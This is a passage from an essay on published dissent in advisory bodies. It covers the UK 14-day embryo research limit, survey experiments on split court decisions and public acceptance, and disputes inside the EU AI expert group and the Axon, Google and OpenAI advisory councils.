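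The regulator has since joined those who want a change. In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise the Act, and in 2024 its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced that it recommended extending the limit to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* quotes his argument that research after day 14 would improve understanding of a "black box" period of development. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics said that researchers destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, although they have the techniques to continue.

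On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) finished its own review and recommended a maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The council had consulted widely, including through a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Its plan for the review, *Reviewing the 14 day rule*, gave the expert working group the aim of "producing a consensus report". Agreement among the group's members is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in a group as free to publish dissents as Warnock's.

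Neither body can change the law. The limit is still 14 days, and the government has announced no decision to replace it.

### What each tool postpones

The Warnock Committee relied on a time limit and a licensing body. Other councils have proposed moratoria and review dates. All four compromises let people act before they agree on a principle, but each leaves different questions for later.

| | What it settles now | What it leaves for later |
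|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Which experiments are illegal | Whether the limit should move once scientists can reach it |
| Licensing body | Who judges each project | How to judge projects that nobody has yet proposed |
| Moratorium | That nobody may go ahead for now | Whether anyone ever may |
| Review date | When legislators must reconsider the rule | What they should decide |

A time limit works best when the activity has a natural scale, such as days of development, and when both sides prefer a point on that scale to no agreement. It does little for people who object to the activity itself, as Carriline, Marshall and Walker did. Warnock acknowledged that there was no halfway position between controlled research and none, so by allowing research the committee decided the moral question against these three rather than leaving it open.

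A licensing body can handle cases that the original drafters did not foresee. Franklin quotes a study by Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler that lists practices the HFEA approved one by one, including deriving stem cells from surplus embryos, creating embryos for research by cloning, and using animal eggs to reprogram human cells. Extensive public consultation accompanied these decisions, and none caused the political deadlock seen in Germany or the United States. But opponents have to trust the people who grant the licences, and they may find it hard to resist a series of small approvals, each similar to the last.

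The Nuffield Council's proposal would rely less on the time limit and more on each project's licence to control how long embryos can be kept in culture. At present, anyone who knows that an embryo has been in culture for 20 days knows that somebody has broken the law. Under the proposal, they would also need to know what the project's licence allowed. Inspectors could still count the days, but the public would depend more on the HFEA to choose a suitable number of days for each project.

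A moratorium favours whichever side prefers that nothing happen. It makes most sense if the delay is likely to produce useful information or a less controversial technique. Cavaliere notes, for example, that scientists can now obtain embryonic stem cells by biopsy without destroying the embryo, which removes one objection to using such cells. In 2002, the majority of President Bush's council proposed four more years of debate on cloning research. More debate might change some minds, but would not by itself show what we owe an embryo. A moratorium can also become indefinite, as happened when officials extended the one on fetal tissue transplants against their advisers' recommendation.

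A review date obliges legislators to reopen a question, but its effect depends on what happens if they do nothing. Under a sunset clause, like the one in the 1997 proposal for a temporary ban on cloning children, the rule lapses unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to win a new vote. If the law only requires a review, the rule stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to change it.

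Legislators can also miss a review date. France's 1994 bioethics law required Parliament to re-examine it within five years, but Parliament did not complete the revision until 2004. Later versions have also included review clauses, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update might change for embryo research. Even a late review gives every side a reason to prepare its case and a chance to be heard without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

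### Does such a compromise last?

Critics of the 14-day limit worry that a provisional limit will become permanent because nobody wants to reopen the argument, even after the reasons for having it have weakened. They also worry about the opposite, that the limit will be relaxed as soon as it stops anyone from doing what they want.

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, makes the second criticism in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She points out that the rule barely restricted scientists while embryos survived for only a few days, and that scientists began asking to extend the limit when they seemed able to keep embryos alive past it. She therefore wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only a symbol of what the public would accept. She also objects that the scientists who promise medical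 benefits from longer experiments stand to gain most directly from a change.

The history supports Smajdor on the timing. However, the limit has not moved, about ten years after scientists came within a day or two of it. British researchers now end experiments that they could continue, so the rule does constrain them. A purely symbolic limit would probably have changed sooner, though ten years is a short test and both the regulator and the Nuffield Council want to end the limit.

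Whether an extension would be a slippery slope depends partly on the argument for it. Blackshaw and Rodger criticise the argument that a 14-day-old research embryo has no moral claim because it can no longer be implanted successfully. The same would be true of an older embryo or even a fetus in a laboratory, so this argument could justify one extension after another. Greely's argument has a natural stopping point. He would allow research through the first four or five weeks, because miscarried or aborted embryos of that age are very difficult to obtain. After that, researchers can study such tissue instead, so they have less need to grow embryos for longer.

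But that stopping point depends on what researchers can obtain and what they want to know, and either could change. The secretariat warned the committee in 1983 about basing a limit on such practical considerations. The proposed 30-day limit would also abandon part of the original reasoning. According to Blackshaw and Rodger, the committee noted that 14 days fell safely before the central nervous system begins to form, at around day 22, which ruled out any possibility of pain. The Nuffield Council wants a later limit partly so that researchers can study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Even the early estimate that Blackshaw and Rodger cite for when pain becomes possible is 12 weeks, well after the proposed limit. But supporters of that limit still need a new moral argument, rather than an updated version of the committee's.

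People also disagree about what the opponents of research were promised. The 1984 report said that new technology would eventually require further thought, so it did not present the limit as permanent. But politicians used the limit to win support for research, and people who accepted the research because of the limit may reasonably feel cheated if it moves. Cavaliere thinks the limit is valuable because it is a compromise between moral views. She thinks any decision to change it should take account of public trust and continuing moral disagreement, as well as the benefits of research and what scientists can do.

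Defenders of the original compromise can reply that it kept research legal and supervised for more than 30 years. In 1982, according to Franklin, it was unclear whether most of the public or Parliament supported embryo research or even IVF, so a ban was a real possibility. In the United States, by contrast, legislators deadlocked over cloning embryos for research. The 14-day limit may not explain the different outcomes, since British governments can usually pass their bills more easily than American presidents can. But it gave a government that wanted to permit research a definite restriction to offer people who were uneasy about the research.

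The Warnock Committee could have reduced the later suspicion by adding a review date. Its proposed authority was to advise the government on new developments, but nobody had to reconsider the limit by a set date. As a result, the main challenge came from people who had just learned how to do a particular kind of experiment and wanted to do it. If Parliament had scheduled a review for 2000, it would have debated the limit when seven days was still the practical maximum. Legislators could have said in advance what evidence would justify a later limit, and scientists asking for one after 2016 would have had to meet a standard that was already set.

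## Does published disagreement reduce public acceptance?

The Warnock Committee printed its members' dissents, and Parliament still enacted its main proposals. This shows how legislators treated a divided committee, but not whether the public thought less of its advice. Bogner and Menz's study doesn't show this either, because it examined what politicians said. Survey experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers describe the same decision to all participants, tell one randomly chosen group that the decision-makers agreed and another that they split, and compare the groups' reactions.

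Much of this research concerns courts, where judges have long worried about dissent. Chief Justice Earl Warren negotiated a unanimous ruling against school segregation in 1954 because he feared that a split would encourage resistance. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) quotes Judge Learned Hand's warning that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends. Charles Evans Hughes, a former justice and future chief justice, acknowledged in 1928 that unanimity impresses the public, but he thought judges with strong conflicting views should not pretend to agree, whatever the effect on public opinion.

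### Trust, support and acceptance

Suppose a panel decides that an AI model should refuse to write political messages tailored to individual voters. A campaign manager may trust the panel, meaning she considers it honest and competent, but not support the policy because she thinks the rule is wrong. She may still accept the decision, meaning she does not lobby to overturn it even though she dislikes it.

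Published dissent could have different effects on whether people agree with a rule, whether they think the panel was candid, and whether they accept the rule even if they disagree with it. The minority's arguments might turn an undecided reader against the rule while also convincing her that the panel was candid. A survey that asked only whether she "approved" would miss this. When a panel's members expect their dispute to last, acceptance is arguably the most important of these outcomes, because some people will dislike any rule the panel chooses.

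Political scientists call lasting goodwill towards an institution "diffuse support", which includes goodwill from people who dislike a particular decision. Many treat it as a measure of legitimacy in the sociological sense. They disagree about how to measure it, and *Trust in the (Measures of Legitimacy of) Courts* (2026) describes the common practice of asking about "trust in courts" as contested. A person may report trust only because they liked the latest ruling.

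### Experiments on divided courts

*Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (Salamone, 2011) describes an early experiment in which Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) asked a random sample of people about an imaginary court decision on Florida's ballots from the disputed 2000 presidential election. Some read that almost every judge had agreed, and others that the judges had split along party lines. The split made little difference to whether people would go along with the decision.

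Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) objected that views of that election were too polarised for a vote count to change them. They gave political science students at the University of California, Davis, mock news reports of rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, randomly varying whether the justices were unanimous, which side won, and whether the ruling followed precedent. Students said whether they agreed with each ruling and whether they accepted it as final or thought somebody should challenge it.

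Unanimity increased agreement on all three subjects among students who already favoured the outcome. Salamone reports no such effect among the students who had opposed it, but Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, writes that unanimity raised their support too. Salamone also notes that students are a narrow sample and that their reaction to a split decision may have depended on what they read about precedent.

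Winners and losers have reasons to interpret a split vote differently. The loser learns that at least one judge agreed with her, which suggests that the court considered her arguments before rejecting them. Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority decides, has found that people care about such consideration when they judge an outcome. The winner needs less reassurance, and he learns from a five-to-four vote that four judges think he is wrong and that one more could have reversed the result.

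Salamone tested this idea on 600 people from across the United States. He first asked for their views on several policies, then showed them short reports of invented Supreme Court rulings on same-sex unions, employers' access to text messages on company phones, and whether people must try mediation before suing over a contract. The reports gave the vote as 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4, or did not mention it. He then asked people whether they agreed with the ruling and, if not, whether they accepted it as final or wanted an effort to change it.

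The table shows the percentage of people on the losing side who accepted each ruling. Salamone counted anyone who agreed with a ruling as accepting it. After reading the report, 10 to 19 per cent of the losing side said they agreed with the ruling on same-sex unions, 17 to 25 per cent with the one on privacy and 20 to 33 per cent with the one on contracts, depending on the vote.

| Ruling | No vote given | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
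|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | 28 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Employee privacy | 32 | 41 | 45 | 46 |
| Contract disputes | 29 | 46 | 46 | 38 |

The vote made no clear difference on same-sex unions, the subject people felt most strongly about. On contracts, which few people felt strongly about, a large majority vote raised acceptance by about 17 points. On privacy, people who saw a split vote accepted the ruling more often than those who saw no vote, but the difference was not statistically significant.

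Salamone then used matching, which reweights the participants so that the groups are similar in age, income, ideology and other traits. This roughly doubled the effect on privacy, to about 30 points for either kind of split, and made it statistically significant. He concluded that dissent can help losers accept a ruling on a moderately prominent issue.

The 30-point figure should be treated with caution. Each comparison involved only about 130 people, so the result may depend heavily on how the method weighted a few of them. Salamone also made 36 comparisons, covering three rulings, three votes, winners and losers, and two outcomes. About two would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After matching, four passed, although the two on privacy also passed a stricter 1 per cent test.

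After matching, the vote had no significant effect on how many people agreed with any of the rulings. Salamone inferred that the vote affected people's willingness to live with a decision they still disliked. But with groups this small, only differences of about 20 points can be reliably detected, so a modest effect on agreement remains possible. On contracts, a large majority raised agreement among the losing side by 10 or 11 points before matching, so much of the extra acceptance may have come from people who changed their minds about the ruling.

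Bentsen ran a larger experiment in late 2016, with 1,085 people from a panel representative of Norwegian adults. They imagined Supreme Court decisions on whether children of illegal immigrants could stay if their parents were deported, whether employers could read messages on work phones, and how neighbours should settle disputes. Some were told that the judges were unanimous, some that they had split three to two, and some nothing about the vote. Everyone then rated how acceptable the decision would be.

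News of a split vote raised acceptance of the asylum decision by about nine percentage points, compared with hearing nothing about the vote. It raised acceptance of the other two decisions by about four points, which was not significant. News of a unanimous vote raised acceptance of the asylum decision by five points, which was also not significant. Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how they reacted to the vote.

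Bentsen plausibly attributes the nine-point increase to procedural justice, but the acceptance ratings alone cannot confirm this. The subject divided the country, with 39 per cent of participants in favour of letting the children stay and 44 per cent against, so people may instead have found a split court more believable.

The evidence that a split vote bothers winners is weaker than the evidence that it pleases losers, because it comes mainly from the students in California. Winners in Salamone's study did not react to the vote, but 85 to 97 per cent of them accepted the ruling in every group, so a unanimous vote could not have raised acceptance much.

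Salamone and Bentsen both compared each kind of vote with giving no information about the vote. A council choosing between a published split and a united front needs to compare those two directly. In Norway, acceptance was about four points higher after a split than after a unanimous decision on asylum, and about one point lower on neighbours' disputes. In Salamone's figures before matching, a 5–4 vote did five points better than a unanimous one on privacy and eight points worse on contracts. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance in these samples. They give no good reason to expect that publishing disagreement greatly reduces acceptance, but they do not establish that it increases acceptance.

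People's views of the outcome mattered much more. Among Norwegians who heard nothing about the vote, those who opposed the asylum decision were 53 points less likely to accept it than those who favoured it. Researchers are still testing how much unanimity adds to a court's legitimacy. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) uses three experiments based on real Supreme Court rulings and stresses the limits of consensus as a source of legitimacy.

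### When the experts disagree about facts

Disagreement among scientists seems to reduce public acceptance more. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment that varied the level of scientific certainty. Even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy.

If support for a policy falls when scientists' disagreement is published, that need not mean that people trust the scientists less. Suppose a woman would support a costly ban on a chemical only if she thought it at least 80 per cent likely to cause cancer. If she bases her estimate of that probability on the share of toxicologists who think it does, she will support the ban when she hears that 95 of 100 think so and oppose it when she hears that only 70 do, while trusting toxicologists equally in both cases. Hiding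 the 30 dissenters would win her support by misleading her about the evidence.

A disagreement purely about values would give a reader no reason to change her estimate of the harm, but she may not be able to tell whether the disagreement is about values or facts. A panel can help by stating whether its members disagree about the size of the harm or about how much harm would justify a restriction.

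Admitting uncertainty is a milder test of public acceptance than publishing disagreement, because the source qualifies its own claim and no other expert contradicts it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reported five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read about a statistic, such as the unemployment figure, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. Trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words instead of as a numerical range.

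By analogy with publishing a range around an unemployment figure, a panel might lose less trust by reporting a vote of six to three, with the point in dispute, than by writing that "a range of views exists". The analogy is imperfect because readers can judge from the range how wrong the figure might be, but they cannot judge from a vote on a moral question how likely the majority is to be wrong.

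### How reporters may change the effect

Few people read judgments or ethics reports, and most hear about them from journalists, who may cover a divided decision less favorably. Salamone found that dissent made front-page coverage of a Supreme Court ruling more likely, even after he allowed for other features that make a case newsworthy. He also found that narrower majorities drew more critical coverage.

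Zilis (2017), in *The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus*, examined how three American newspapers covered a random sample of prominent rulings from 1981 to 2007. About 78 per cent of the coverage of unanimous rulings was favourable, against 63 per cent for divided ones. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Zilis estimated 79 per cent for unanimous rulings and 58 per cent for 5–4 rulings. In the average 5,600 words of coverage, readers would also see about 450 words quoted from a unanimous opinion, but about 170 from the majority opinion in a 5–4 case.

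Zilis also tested whether the tone of coverage matters. He recruited people online and showed them reports of a real ruling about a university's refusal to pay for printing a student religious magazine. One version described supporters praising the decision and another described opponents criticising it. People who read about the praise supported the ruling significantly more. He found similar results for other rulings, including those on gun rights and congressional term limits.

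Dissent might therefore reduce support through press coverage even if the vote itself has little effect. The link between votes and coverage is the weak point in this argument. Votes in real cases are not randomly assigned, so a case may divide the justices and attract criticism for the same reason, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Zilis's experiment varied the tone of the news report, not the vote, so it does not show how much a dissent would reduce support.

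This possibility still matters to a council because the court experiments gave people a neutral sentence about the vote, whereas a real minority report contains arguments that journalists and campaigners can quote. Depending on how good those arguments are, the public could react worse or better than it would to a bare vote count.

### What carries over to a values panel

Courts are an imperfect model for an AI values panel because people usually have to obey a court, whatever they think of it. They may accept an adverse ruling because resistance is pointless or because they respect the legal system. A panel that advises a company cannot count on either reason. The results do not generalise easily even among courts, since Salamone found no similar effect of dissent in lower-court rulings.

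A new panel also lacks an established court's reputation. In Bentsen's asylum case, acceptance on the losing side was almost 50 per cent higher among people with the highest regard for the court than among those with very low regard. Bentsen could not assign regard at random, so this does not prove that it caused the acceptance. But people may see a split as a sign of incompetence on a panel they barely know, even if they would see the same split as a sign of fairness on a respected court.

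The more serious gap is that participants in these court experiments never learned that a unanimous decision had concealed a dispute. The geneticists Beatty describes feared losing authority if the public saw them disagree, but a fair comparison also has to include the risk that a council that hides its disputes will lose authority if somebody later publishes the drafts.

Suppose acceptance is *U* after an apparently unanimous report, *D* after an openly divided one, and *E* after people discover that the unanimity was false. If the chance of discovery is *q*, concealment produces average acceptance of (1 − *q*)*U* + *qE*. When *U* is higher than *D* and *E* is lower, openness does better if

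*q* > (*U* − *D*) / (*U* − *E*).

With invented values of 50 per cent for *U*, 46 per cent for *D* and 30 per cent for *E*, openness produces higher expected acceptance than concealment if the chance of discovery exceeds 20 per cent. If *D* is at least as high as *U*, as it was in the Norwegian asylum case, concealment doesn't increase acceptance even if nobody finds out. This calculation concerns only sociological legitimacy, because deceiving people does not increase a panel's normative legitimacy.

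### An experiment that would test the question

Researchers could test this with a realistic news report about a panel drafting a model constitution. Some weeks beforehand, they would ask a representative sample of adults about several possible rules for AI models, including one on tailored political messages. Each person would then read that the panel had adopted or rejected that rule. The researchers would choose the outcome at random, so that people with either view could be on the losing side.

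Researchers would also randomly vary what the report said about the panel's agreement. One group would read that all nine members agreed, a second that they split six to three, and a third would read about the same split along with the minority's reasons. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the reasons had an effect beyond that of the split itself. All participants would answer separate questions about their trust in the panel, their support for the rule, their willingness to let it stand, and whether they thought the panel had treated both sides fairly. They could also sign a petition to reopen the rule, which would test whether their stated acceptance matched their behavior.

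Two weeks later, half of those who had read about a unanimous panel would read that leaked drafts showed three members objecting. The other half would get a neutral update, as would the people who had been told about the split from the start. The researchers would then repeat all their questions before telling everyone that the panel and the leak were invented.

The study would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in acceptance when about half of people accept the rule, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people on the losing side in each group. The second stage has four such groups, so if half of all participants lose, it would need close to 13,000 people, plus extra to replace dropouts.

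The results would provide estimates of *U*, *D* and *E* for people on the losing side. No survey can estimate *q*, the chance of discovery, because it depends on how many people have seen the drafts and how long they would all have to keep quiet.

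## What happened when AI advisory bodies disagreed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI and then policy recommendations. Disagreements among its 52 members became public. Even before the guidelines came out in April 2019, one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was publicly criticising the removal of content from them.

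### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The group had 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society, according to slides by Metzinger that the European Parliament published. They had nine months to finish the guidelines. Smuha (2019) writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members criticised this deadline. She coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote the article in her own name.

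Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification and AI systems that hide what they are. A leaked early draft of the guidelines listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*.

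The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation on 18 December 2018. By then, the list had become one of "critical concerns". It covered much the same practices but no longer ruled them all out. The group also stated in the draft that its members "did not reach agreement" on how far these practices raised concerns, and it asked the public for comments. More than 500 people responded, and Smuha writes that they were as divided as the members on the most disputed points.

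The draft was more honest than the final guidelines about the members' disagreement. The final guidelines still gave examples of critical concerns, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. Their first page said that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in the document, but readers could not tell from this that some members had wanted to forbid these practices and others had refused.

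Metzinger slightly overstated the change when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles were left. The final text describes some rights as absolute, giving human dignity as an example, and says that a system should not go ahead in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledged in his slides that such situations could arise. But the leaked draft named the products that should not go ahead, whereas the final text leaves developers to judge whether a particular product allows an acceptable trade-off.

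### The passage on long-term risk

The December draft also had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which discussed AI that might become conscious, make its own moral judgements, or build ever more powerful successors without supervision. The draft conceded that these developments might be very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm was great enough to justify spending money on understanding the risks. A note above the passage described it as "highly controversial" among the members.

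Two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. The final guidelines reduced it to a footnote saying that "some of us" saw such developments as possible long-term risks while "many others" thought this unrealistic. Smuha does not mention the threat, but she confirms that members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting. Most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether these developments were among those risks.

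That disagreement was largely factual, and each side was making predictions that later events could test. The 2018 draft described all existing AI as "domain-specific", which is no longer true now that general-purpose models are in wide use. The footnote gives neither side's predictions or reasons, so readers can learn little from it about which members judged the technology better.

Because the group was trying to adopt its text by consensus, the threat gave Dignum and Floridi much the same power as the ninth member in the tube-feeding example. The others could have published without them, but its ethics guidelines would have been less credible if two of the group's few ethicists had walked out.

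### Who removed the red lines

Metzinger blames industry, as does Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member. She told Klöver and Fanta that companies had played down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the published account comes mostly from people who lost the argument.

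According to the draft, automatic identification can help detect fraud and terrorist financing, and autonomous weapons might reduce the number of bystanders killed. A flat prohibition would have given up these benefits. Some readers and members also found the draft's tone too negative, though others found it too optimistic. After publication, eco (2019), an association of internet companies, welcomed the guidelines and accepted that its members shared responsibility for the social questions AI raises. This shows that at least part of the industry was content with the result, but not who wrote the guidelines.

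Smuha disputes that one side imposed its view, arguing that the consensus rule prevented this. She adds that opinions on the most controversial points, including long-term risk, often did not split between industry and everyone else. The details Klöver and Fanta report partly support her, since a Zalando employee helped draft the red lines and two academics led the opposition to the passage on long-term risk.

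The consensus rule also let any group block a text. Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the 52 members as industry, including lobbying associations. That is one short of a majority, so industry alone could not have won a vote to delete the red lines, but under the consensus rule it could block any text that contained them.

Another member, Gry Hasselbalch, thought the negotiation had been a success. In *A human centric approach to AI*, her comments on the day of publication, she called the public picture of industry against civil society very simplistic, although she also objected to the secrecy of such processes. She thought an ethics guideline was not enough for citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, which only regulation could deal with properly.

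Two months later, Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group's 52 experts spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens in their policy recommendations. Part of the earlier dispute may therefore have been about the group's task. Some members could have opposed a practice but thought that a prohibition belonged in advice to governments rather than in voluntary guidance for companies. If so, the guidelines could have explained this in a sentence.

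The Commission holds that it asked for non-binding guidelines and got them. It endorsed their seven main requirements on the day they appeared, and it still describes the group's work as "central" to its approach to AI. But a year later, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had written its 2020 White Paper on AI without any direct input from the group. They also complained that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can draw on a group's published reports without consulting the group again.

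### A right to dissent that nobody used

Metzinger had an official way to dissent. The *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* allowed members who voted against a report or abstained to have their reasons annexed to it. Smuha describes the right more broadly, writing that any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. All 52 members signed, and none wrote a dissenting opinion.

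Metzinger's opinion of the guidelines suggests why. In a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. Someone who holds both opinions has little reason to reject the whole document, yet the rules offered an annex only to members who had declined to support it in a vote. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no such vote took place. A right to sign the document while objecting to one passage would have suited him better.

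He may also have preferred a newspaper because more people would read it. But a newspaper article is a worse record than an annex. The members who wanted the red lines removed did not have to answer the article, and the group's rules kept their deliberations confidential. The guidelines themselves do not mention his objection.

Some of the EU's newer rules make it even easier to mistake silence for agreement. A scientific panel of independent experts advises on the enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel is to adopt voting rules that include a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. A member who has doubts but no time to write them down therefore counts as a supporter.

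### The red lines and the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They only partly overlap with the concerns in the group's 2018 draft.

| Concern in the 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, and bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping |
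| Covert AI systems | No general ban, but people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |
| Long-term risks | No ban, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks |

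The Act also bans practices that the draft did not single out, such as inferring employees' emotions at work and using only a personality profile to predict that someone will commit a crime.

There is little evidence of a direct connection between Metzinger's red lines and the law that followed. The group's policy recommendations of June 2019 may have carried some of his ideas forward, but other people were asking for the same thing. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, responded to the guidelines by urging the Commission to lay down red lines. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, had already promised legislation on AI. Elected politicians then spent three years negotiating over the Commission's proposal.

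The comparison shows how much the decision rule matters. A legislature can ban social scoring by majority vote, while the expert group needed nearly all its members to agree. The lack of red lines in the guidelines was therefore not good evidence that most experts, or most Europeans, opposed red lines.

### When an advisory board disagrees with its own company

Members of the EU group disagreed with one another. An advisory board can also disagree with the company that appointed it, as happened at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment.

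Axon told its AI ethics board in 2021 that it was considering a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four to recommend that Axon not proceed with a narrow pilot study, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*. In the pilot, police could use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. Board members understood that the company might go ahead anyway.

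A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan. The company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and consider installing them in schools. The board's chairman, the law professor Barry Friedman, says in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. On 6 June nine members resigned from the board, which had 12 members according to both The Markup and Fortune (2022).

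If all 12 members voted, as the total suggests, then at least one of the nine who resigned had supported the pilot. The vote and the resignations were about different questions. Members who disagreed about whether police should test an armed drone could agree that a board is pointless if the company ignores its promise to consult it. The departing members wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before, and that they had accepted this because their role was only advisory. But they could not accept the company "rushing ahead" while they urged caution.

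Axon halted the project at about the same time. Both the resignations and the public criticism, which had begun as soon as Smith made his announcement, may have contributed. EFF, a digital rights group, had encouraged people to question him in an online discussion. Axon was still interested in the field after the halt, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes military drones.

The public learned the board's detailed reasons for opposing the pilot only in January 2023, when the nine former members released a report with the Policing Project (2023), a centre at New York University that had provided the board's staff. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* says that the majority took Axon's proposed safeguards seriously but voted no because of deeper problems with policing. They worried that officers would use force more often and would deploy the drones disproportionately against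 Black people and other marginalised groups. The board had also commissioned a research review, which found mixed evidence on whether Tasers increase the use of force. These findings would have been more useful to police departments considering such a drone if they had been published before the announcement.

Google announced an eight-member external advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had given any advice. Thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, publicly withdrew, and Floridi, also a member, criticised James's appointment on social media. The dispute was about who should sit on the council, and Google had not publicly set out how it chose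 members or how they could object to one another. A procedure for recording dissent would probably not have saved the council, because its critics did not want James to take part at all.

A more recent case involves a united council. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced eight outside experts. Within hours, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not warned his staff.

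In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that the council had objected. According to Engadget's summary, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, all eight members had warned that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to get access. The second warning was a factual prediction with some support, since OpenAI's age-estimation system was at one point mistaking about 12 per cent of minors for adults.

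OpenAI had said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". That division of labour is reasonable, but outsiders can hold a company accountable for rejecting advice only if they know what the advice was. In this case, they learned it from a newspaper five months after the announcement.

OpenAI shelved the plan later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* names investors and internal resistance as decisive. The council's unanimous opposition had not stopped work on the feature in the preceding months.

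### Why objections come out late

An adviser who loses an argument can stay silent, put an objection in the official record, resign, or talk to a journalist. When the record has no suitable place for the objection, only the other three options remain. Advisers who resign lose any further influence, and talking to a journalist may breach confidentiality, so most will do neither until they think the matter is serious and have given up on persuasion. By then the company or government has usually announced its decision.

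The delay also changes what the public hears. Friedman's board had weighed evidence about Tasers and voted on a limited pilot, but the news in June 2022 was that nine people had quit. Likewise, headlines about the OpenAI council's discussions featured one member's remark that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

These cases came to light because somebody resigned or spoke to the press. Other advisers have presumably lost arguments and said nothing, so the cases do not show that suppressed disagreement usually becomes public. But they show that when it does, it tends to come out in a form less useful to everyone than a written dissent would have been.

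### Two bodies that publish disagreement routinely

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board deals mainly with what people publish, including AI-generated images, and does not write values for AI models. But its members often disagree about values such as free expression and protection from abuse. Under the board's charter, a panel of members first seeks consensus. If the members cannot agree, the majority decides, and the panel also explains the minority's view in the published decision.

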